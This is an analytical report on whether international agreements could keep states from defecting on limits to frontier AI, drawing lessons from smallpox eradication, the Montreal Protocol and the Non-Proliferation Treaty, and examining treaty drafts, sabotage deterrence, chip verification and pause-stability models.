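*Somalia and Djibouti*, in the official history, reports that Somali health staff had known about the smallpox outbreak and hoped to contain it in secret. Somalia was close to war with Ethiopia, and it would have been humiliating to be the last infected country after its rival had eliminated the disease. Officially, 34 smallpox patients entered hospital in Mogadishu in 1976. An unofficial register, which WHO saw only in 1978, listed more than 500.

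Somalia's government at first kept WHO's smallpox epidemiologists out of patients' homes and would not let them search the rest of the country. WHO offered $350,000 for a search, and the health minister demanded $2 million. When a national search finally began in March 1977, it found smallpox throughout the south. The government then declared an emergency and accepted help from many countries. Somalia recorded 3,229 cases that year, and the last person fell ill on 26 October. WHO spent more there in 1977 than the minister had demanded.

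*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that Iran and Iraq had also suppressed notifications a few years before Somalia hid its cases. None of the three gained anything from the disease itself, so fear of embarrassment may lead a state to conceal a failure even when it has no material reason to defect. WHO therefore didn't rely on governments' word that the disease was gone. Independent commissions visited 63 countries, normally at least two years after the last known case, so that everyone else could confidently stop vaccinating.

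### Keeping outsiders out of the market

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Barrett thinks the ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. On this reading, the remaining problems were that poorer countries had less reason to join and that factories could move to countries that stayed out.

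The Montreal Protocol deals with the second problem through trade restrictions. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, and the restrictions extend to products that contain CFCs. Barrett credits the threat of these sanctions with deterring free riders.

His five-state example shows how such a threat can work. A state in that example gained 1 by staying out of a treaty that at least two others had joined. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.4, and refusing costs the members nothing. With two members, an outsider loses 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gains, so it stays out. With three members it loses 1.2, so it joins, and the last state then has even more reason to join. The treaty can therefore stall at two members, but once it has three, the rest join.

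The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances. This helped it start with enough members for its trade restrictions to cut a non-member off from most of the market. Members also had their own reason to enforce the restrictions, which kept production from moving abroad. This probably made the threat of sanctions more credible than if enforcement had only hurt the members.

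The treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. From 1991, a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer members, paid their additional costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had received more than $3 billion by 2015.

If Barrett is right about the industrial countries, the Protocol is weak evidence that a treaty can make leading states give up something they want to keep. It is better evidence that trade restrictions and payments can get other states to join.

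### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The Protocol faced a serious violation in the 2010s. Production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010 apart from minor exemptions. Scientists measure its concentration in the air at remote sites around the world. According to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), the concentration fell as expected until 2013, then fell more slowly. Somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

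Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported the rise in emissions in 2018. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts the increase at more than 13,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, or 25% above the average for 2002–2012. Remote measurements could show that emissions had risen, but not where. Researchers then used frequent readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no station close enough.

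Companies seem to have been responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by journalists and environmental investigators that Chinese foam makers were still using the chemical, although the atmospheric data couldn't show which industry the emissions came from. China's environment ministry disputed the findings, but HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that the ministry agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production. The authorities also closed some illegal plants.

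Emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about their level before 2012. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the Protocol and quotes Montzka as saying that the treaty appears to have passed the test.

The excess emissions lasted about six years, and no one announced them for the first five. If they averaged 13,000 tonnes a year, the total was about 78,000 tonnes, or a year and a half of normal emissions. The ozone layer could absorb that because the damage depends on the total quantity emitted. For the same reason, the rest of the world's restraint still limited the damage while the factories were running.

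This case was also easier to resolve than it might have been, because China had little to gain by protecting a few foam makers. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* attributes the Chinese crackdown to the studies and investigations. Exposure was enough, so other members did not have to cut off trade with a country they depended on.

### North Korea leaves the nuclear treaty

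Exposure achieved much less with North Korea. Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept international inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but retracted it before the withdrawal took effect, then announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency, that many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, and that no other member has left.

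North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days later the United Nations Security Council unanimously banned trade with it in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017. The Council kept adding sanctions, and in December 2017 it limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance.

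The sanctions made defection expensive for North Korea but did not reverse it. A government that believes nuclear weapons protect it from invasion will tolerate a great deal of poverty to keep them, particularly when ordinary people bear most of the hardship. Outsiders could not easily use force either, because North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional artillery. No country had this much to gain by defecting from the Montreal Protocol.

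The NPT survived North Korea's defection, most likely because the other members still had their reasons for giving up nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan, the most threatened neighbours, had American promises of protection. A North Korean bomb made little difference to whether a distant country such as Brazil needed its own. Members had also never been promised a world without nuclear weapons under the treaty, so a ninth nuclear state made the world more dangerous without making everyone else's restraint pointless.

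One withdrawal among 190 members makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more successful than it was. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them. Counting North Korea, four states beyond the five recognised powers now have the bomb, and three of them broke no promise under the treaty to get it. South Africa also built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, in the 1980s, and dismantled them before joining in 1991. The treaty's record of compliance is good partly because the states that most wanted the weapons stayed out, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

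### Where limits on AI fit

The table compares the three cases with a limit on frontier AI.

| | Smallpox | Ozone layer | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain from defecting | none, except avoiding embarrassment | lower costs for some firms | security for the government | possibly a decisive lead |
| How visible defection is | Somalia hid it for months | about five years until discovery | tests are obvious, preparations less so | large data centres are hard to hide, better methods are not |
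| Time to respond | months | years | nearly four years from withdrawal to test | perhaps months |
| Does one defection destroy the good? | yes, until the outbreak ends | no | no | yes, if nobody can control or contain the system |

AI limits resemble smallpox eradication only in the last row of the table, and only partly. Refugees carried smallpox back into Bangladesh in 1972 after it had been eliminated there, and the programme had to eliminate it again. Nobody could repeat the effort after losing control of a superintelligence. The incentives differ even more. India already wanted to eradicate smallpox and needed help to do it, whereas a leading AI state would have to give up something valuable. Money for vaccine and helicopters is therefore a poor guide to what such a state would accept.

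An AI agreement would resemble the ozone treaty mainly in that companies could break the rules and outsiders might depend on imports. A company could violate an AI limit without its government's approval, as the Chinese foam makers apparently did with the ozone rules, or move to a country outside the agreement. Frontier developers also depend on advanced chips, which are traded internationally. Trade restrictions could hurt an outsider that has to import its chips, but they would do little against one that makes its own or has already stockpiled enough.

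Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. On ozone, governments could sign a convention in 1985 that committed them mainly to research, then agree on limits two years later. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A monitoring system that took five years to detect a violation, as with CFC-11, would be useless against an AI project that needed only a year.

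The NPT is the closest match in what a defector stands to gain, since a government might see advanced AI, like the bomb, as a guarantee of its survival. Both technologies also have peaceful uses that are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and only a minority of states can build the most dangerous versions. But the NPT has lasted partly because it can tolerate a failure. If a state builds a bomb, its neighbours can still deter it from using the weapon, whereas deterrence would come too late for a superintelligence that nobody could control.

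None of the three cases combines a large private gain from defecting with a good that one defector can destroy. Smallpox eradication depended on every country, but no country wanted to keep the disease. North Korea badly wanted nuclear weapons, but other states could tolerate its defection. The ozone and nuclear treaties are more encouraging for less extreme AI harms, such as more capable hacking tools, because a treaty that most states keep would still reduce the damage.

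### What three cases can't settle

These agreements were chosen for their different payoffs, but all of them survived, so they may not be typical. Finke's survey includes others that fared worse. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Biological Weapons Convention has kept its members, but Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it. That violation is a worrying precedent for any agreement on work that governments can hide in laboratories.

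It is also hard to say how much the treaties themselves achieved. Many NPT members might never have built nuclear weapons, and according to Barrett, industrial countries would have banned CFCs anyway. Because the three cases differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Smallpox, for example, had both the smallest prize and the highest ratio of benefits to costs, so its success is little evidence for the effect of either.

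The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may be a better warning about a race between great powers. It limited the number and size of the main powers' largest warships, and if any member gave notice of withdrawal, the treaty would end for all of them. Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the powers went back to building battleships.

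## What could make defection from AI limits unprofitable, and for how long?

The end of the Washington Naval Treaty freed Japan to build the ships it wanted but also freed the other signatories to do the same, and Japan thought the trade worthwhile. An AI agreement has to make leaving look like a bad trade to every state that could build a dangerous system. It can do so by making defection less likely to succeed, making failure worse for the defector, reducing what a successful defector gains, or giving states more to lose when they leave.

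These levers can partly replace one another. Take a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, values success at 1 and would lose 10 in a catastrophe. As calculated earlier, racing alone gains it 0.45 on average. Now suppose other states have a chance h of stopping its project before it can either succeed or fail, and that it loses F if they do. Racing no longer pays if

F ≥ 0.45 × (1 − h)/h.

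| Chance that others stop the project | Loss needed to deter the state |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 1.35 |
| 10% | 4.05 |

A nearly certain response to defection can be mild, but an unlikely one has to impose a loss several times as large as the gain from defecting successfully. Few states can threaten a great power with a loss that large.

### A halt led by the United States and China

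Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI set out a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

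Members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what people used the chips for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner small enough to avoid inspection could not easily break the main limit.

Better training methods would erode that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes sixteen chips two years today would take the same chips about nine days four years from now. Their draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, a provision they admit is controversial.

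The draft puts several kinds of pressure on states that stay out:

| Measure | What an outsider loses | Who could withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Members refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them | the means to build a large system | a state that makes its own chips or has a stockpile |
| Members may not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research | foreign money, staff and data centres | a state with enough researchers of its own |
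| Only members may own large clusters of AI chips, under inspection | much of the benefit of ordinary AI | a state that wants superintelligence more |
| Members impose sanctions and visa bans | trade and travel | a government that can ignore its people's hardship |
| As a last resort, members sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack it | the project itself | a state that can strike back |

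Refusing to sell chips is probably the strongest of these measures, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Exporting countries would lose sales, but the embargo would also protect the members that enforced it, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did.

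The ban on assistance targets permissive jurisdictions. It would cover, for example, a company in one country that employs somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. The team estimates that the leading AI companies together have only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

A threat to attack a data centre is harder to believe. The draft lets any member carry out such an attack after other measures have failed, and the other members promise not to treat it as aggression. But the attacker would face the retaliation alone, while every country would share the protection. Preventing a catastrophe by force is therefore a best-shot good, and each member might wait for another to act. The draft's precedents include attacks on Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with: the Stuxnet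 computer worm, which destroyed uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on nuclear sites in June 2025.

The draft is weakest against its leading members. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide alone whether to act.

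Scher and colleagues say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, that many of the numbers in their draft are guesses, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI would make it less effective. For example, they assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. Models have improved a great deal since then.

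The treaty would also let existing chips keep running so that people could go on using today's AI. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips means members give up less by joining, but it leaves less time to stop anyone who breaks the treaty.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it. Each side would also suspect the other of secret work and have no way to check. Without the threat of force, they write, "treaties will be reneged".

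That objection is strong against an unenforced promise but weaker against the MIRI draft, which came out eight months later and provides for inspections and force. The two proposals differ mainly in the order of events. MIRI's team wants states to agree on limits and then enforce them, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors think the power to sabotage already imposes a limit.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A rival's superintelligence project threatens a state because it could kill everyone if it fails or leave the rival in charge if it succeeds. In the notation used earlier, a state that waits expects to lose pC + (1 − p)L, where L is its loss if the rival succeeds, so it may prefer to sabotage the project. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, then openly attack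 the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

Whether the threat is credible depends on how much harm retaliation might do. Suppose p is 15%, C is 50, and sabotage works half the time but might start a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

| Loss if the rival succeeds, L | Expected loss from waiting | Highest chance of nuclear war at which sabotage pays |
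|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.35 | 8% |
| 10 | 16 | 16% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |

With these beliefs the threat is credible, since a quiet cyberattack probably carries much less than an 8% risk of nuclear war. A government that put p at 1% and L at 1 would accept a risk of only 1.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI project to be disabled through sabotage if any rival state finds its risk unacceptable. The most alarmed state would therefore decide whether a project continues, whereas in a race without sabotage the most optimistic state decides what happens to everyone. This deterrence helps against a reckless defector, but it also creates a danger of attacks on harmless projects. If five rivals each had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly attacking a harmless project in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 23%.

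Several of their recommendations are meant to prevent such mistakes. States should make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody takes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from a facility that runs ordinary AI services. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. States would have to negotiate most of this, so deterrence does not remove the need for agreements.

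The saboteur bears the burden of enforcement, which may be small if hacking is enough. Unlike most treaty penalties, this threat is meant to work against great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that not even a superpower could protect a frontier data centre. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, they argue, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A small country could not make the same threat against a superpower and would have to hope that another superpower made it.

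History gives some reason to doubt that states would sabotage a rival's AI project. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage also works best against a project that depends on a large, visible data centre, and even then it mostly delays the project. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a standoff based on the threat of sabotage to last for decades.

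### Reducing the defector's head start

A defector gains less if its rivals can respond before it builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA. The idea is to give AI chips a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. The processor could either report on the chip's work or block anything the agreement forbids.

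Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips reported forbidden work instead of refusing to do it. With chips that only report, when one side defects, the other can immediately resume work on its own chips. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its chips gains extra time, because its rival must first work out how to do the same. The exception would be if a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

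They estimate that if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and the first defector has at most a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth W, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0, defecting is better than staying in the agreement when (1 − p)xW is greater than 1. Here p is the probability of catastrophe, and x is the first defector's chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided.

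| First defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter it if W is 1.5 | If W is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 44% |
| 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 63% |

Shortening the head start clearly helps deter a government that values victory only a little more than the present balance, but it does much less to deter one that values victory far more. Counting catastrophe as worse than defeat would lower the risks in the table, but a government that valued victory highly enough would still defect.

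This kind of enforcement is cheap compared with an air strike. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every chip, so that neither had to trust the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the scheme would remain practical even if this raised the extra cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. Inspectors could also take apart one finished chip in every thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance would fall to about 10% if it had tampered with only 100, and a thief might need only one compromised chip to steal a powerful model.

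The technology isn't ready, though. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that chips secure enough to resist a determined state were probably two to five years away. A great power could also make chips without the processor, and other states' intelligence services would have to find them. Most importantly, detection deters defection only if the other side responds by resuming work.

### How long can two rivals keep a pause?

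Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when that response would come in time and when a government would actually carry it out. Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

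If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, the relation is

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. For the catch-up time to be twice the lead, u must be about 3.9, which means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying. The six and twelve months are not measurements. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

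Now suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but in the example their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. A follower that secretly resumes work after a year therefore moves faster than it would have at the start. This shortens the response window, the time a state has to find out that a rival has secretly resumed development and respond before the rival's lead becomes decisive.

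To find out whether the countries would keep the agreement, Gan assigns illustrative values to survival, strategic control and the cost of development. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Each country then has these payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It races secretly and the other responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
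| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.6 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a country caught cheating in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, because the other country resumes work too. Since each country gets 2.5 if both pause, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the window for discovering cheating shrinks, inspectors must do more each month to reach 32%. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is all it gains when both pause instead of racing.

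| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating but would no longer think it worthwhile.

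A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make an average government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. Inspectors would need about six times as much monitoring to cut that to 10%. Even at the start of the pause, this would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

The date also moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

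| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| It takes two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of strategic control in an open race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
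| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | never |

Matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement, in this example from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, and cheating is less attractive. With cheaper monitoring, the game stops applying after month 31.8, because a secret project could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. The agreement therefore doesn't fail at that point.

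Another way to keep defection unprofitable for longer would be to stop adding chips, since growth in their number shortens that period. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips members make each year.

In this example the threat to resume work is credible because racing together has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has only 0.6, but greater danger can undermine that threat. When Gan runs the game with the much higher risks implied by the AI Futures scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than join in, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. This is Barrett's problem again, because extreme danger gives both countries more reason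 to agree but also makes them less willing to carry out the punishment.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the simulation a follower that overtook a waiting leader would later fall behind again. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the two countries may never begin to cooperate even when they could. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because in every variant with a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

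### What a third state would change

Gan considers only two countries, with no outside rivals. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the limits worldwide, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

How long this takes depends largely on chips. Suppose a third state is two years behind when the leaders stop, and never joins them. One of Gan's formulas covers a follower that copies nothing from the leader. The last column adapts that formula to a state that cannot get more chips.

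| Third state's computing power, compared with the leader's | Months to reach the leaders' level if its computing power doubles every six months | If it gets no more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 13 |
| A quarter | 16 | 26 |
| A sixteenth | 24 | 52 |
| A hundredth | 37 | 130 |

An embargo does little against a state that already has as many chips as the leader, but it delays a state with a sixteenth as many by more than two years. Copying the leaders' methods or finding better ones would shorten any such delay.

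The third state has signed nothing, so it has no need to hide its work, and inspections do not restrain it. The two members have to stop it or resume work themselves. Together they could put far more pressure on it than either could alone, but each might leave the other to bear the cost and face the retaliation. Paying the third state to stop might cost less than pressuring it.

If the third country joins instead, every member has another country to monitor. If this doubled each member's monitoring costs without increasing its gains from the agreement, the pause in Gan's example could never begin. The three members could save money by sharing inspection results, but only if they trusted one another's inspectors.

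### Leaving with notice

A state can also leave a treaty legally, and negotiators have to decide how easy leaving should be. Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO countries and China. A country outside it, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a frontier training run and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to leave the agreement and respond before that country overtakes them. Since the fastest construction so far took about four months, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

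The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, to protect the remaining members from the state that leaves. Before leaving, that state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack any later superintelligence project. A long notice period suits this purpose, but a member worried about an outsider would have to wait while the outsider caught up. The negotiators' choice of notice period therefore depends on whether they fear each other more than they fear non-signatories.

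Notice periods do nothing about secret violations. An open departure is less dangerous, because the other members know about it from the first day and can prepare to resume development at the same time. Even so, the departing state could use the months of notice to build data centres and plan its training runs.

If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one. States may also refuse to sign a treaty they can't leave, or break it when their view of the risks changes.

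Finke proposes that the limits last five years at first, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and that great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. This makes F small in the opening calculation, so a great power that badly wanted the prize would have little reason to stay. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they leave out of their own draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or keep important clusters in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left.

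### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable frontier AI may become. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

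The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. A signatory that ignored the Call would lose little besides its reputation, and the two states whose restraint matters most have promised nothing. The alerts could still help, because governments that see the same evidence of danger may come to agree on how great it is.

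In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The MIRI team suggests building on this in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would also begin to track chips and share some of what they found. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

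UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If governments met that deadline with something like the MIRI draft and it took effect at once, members would have another 120 days to gather their chips. Inspectors could begin checking a halt properly in about March 2028.
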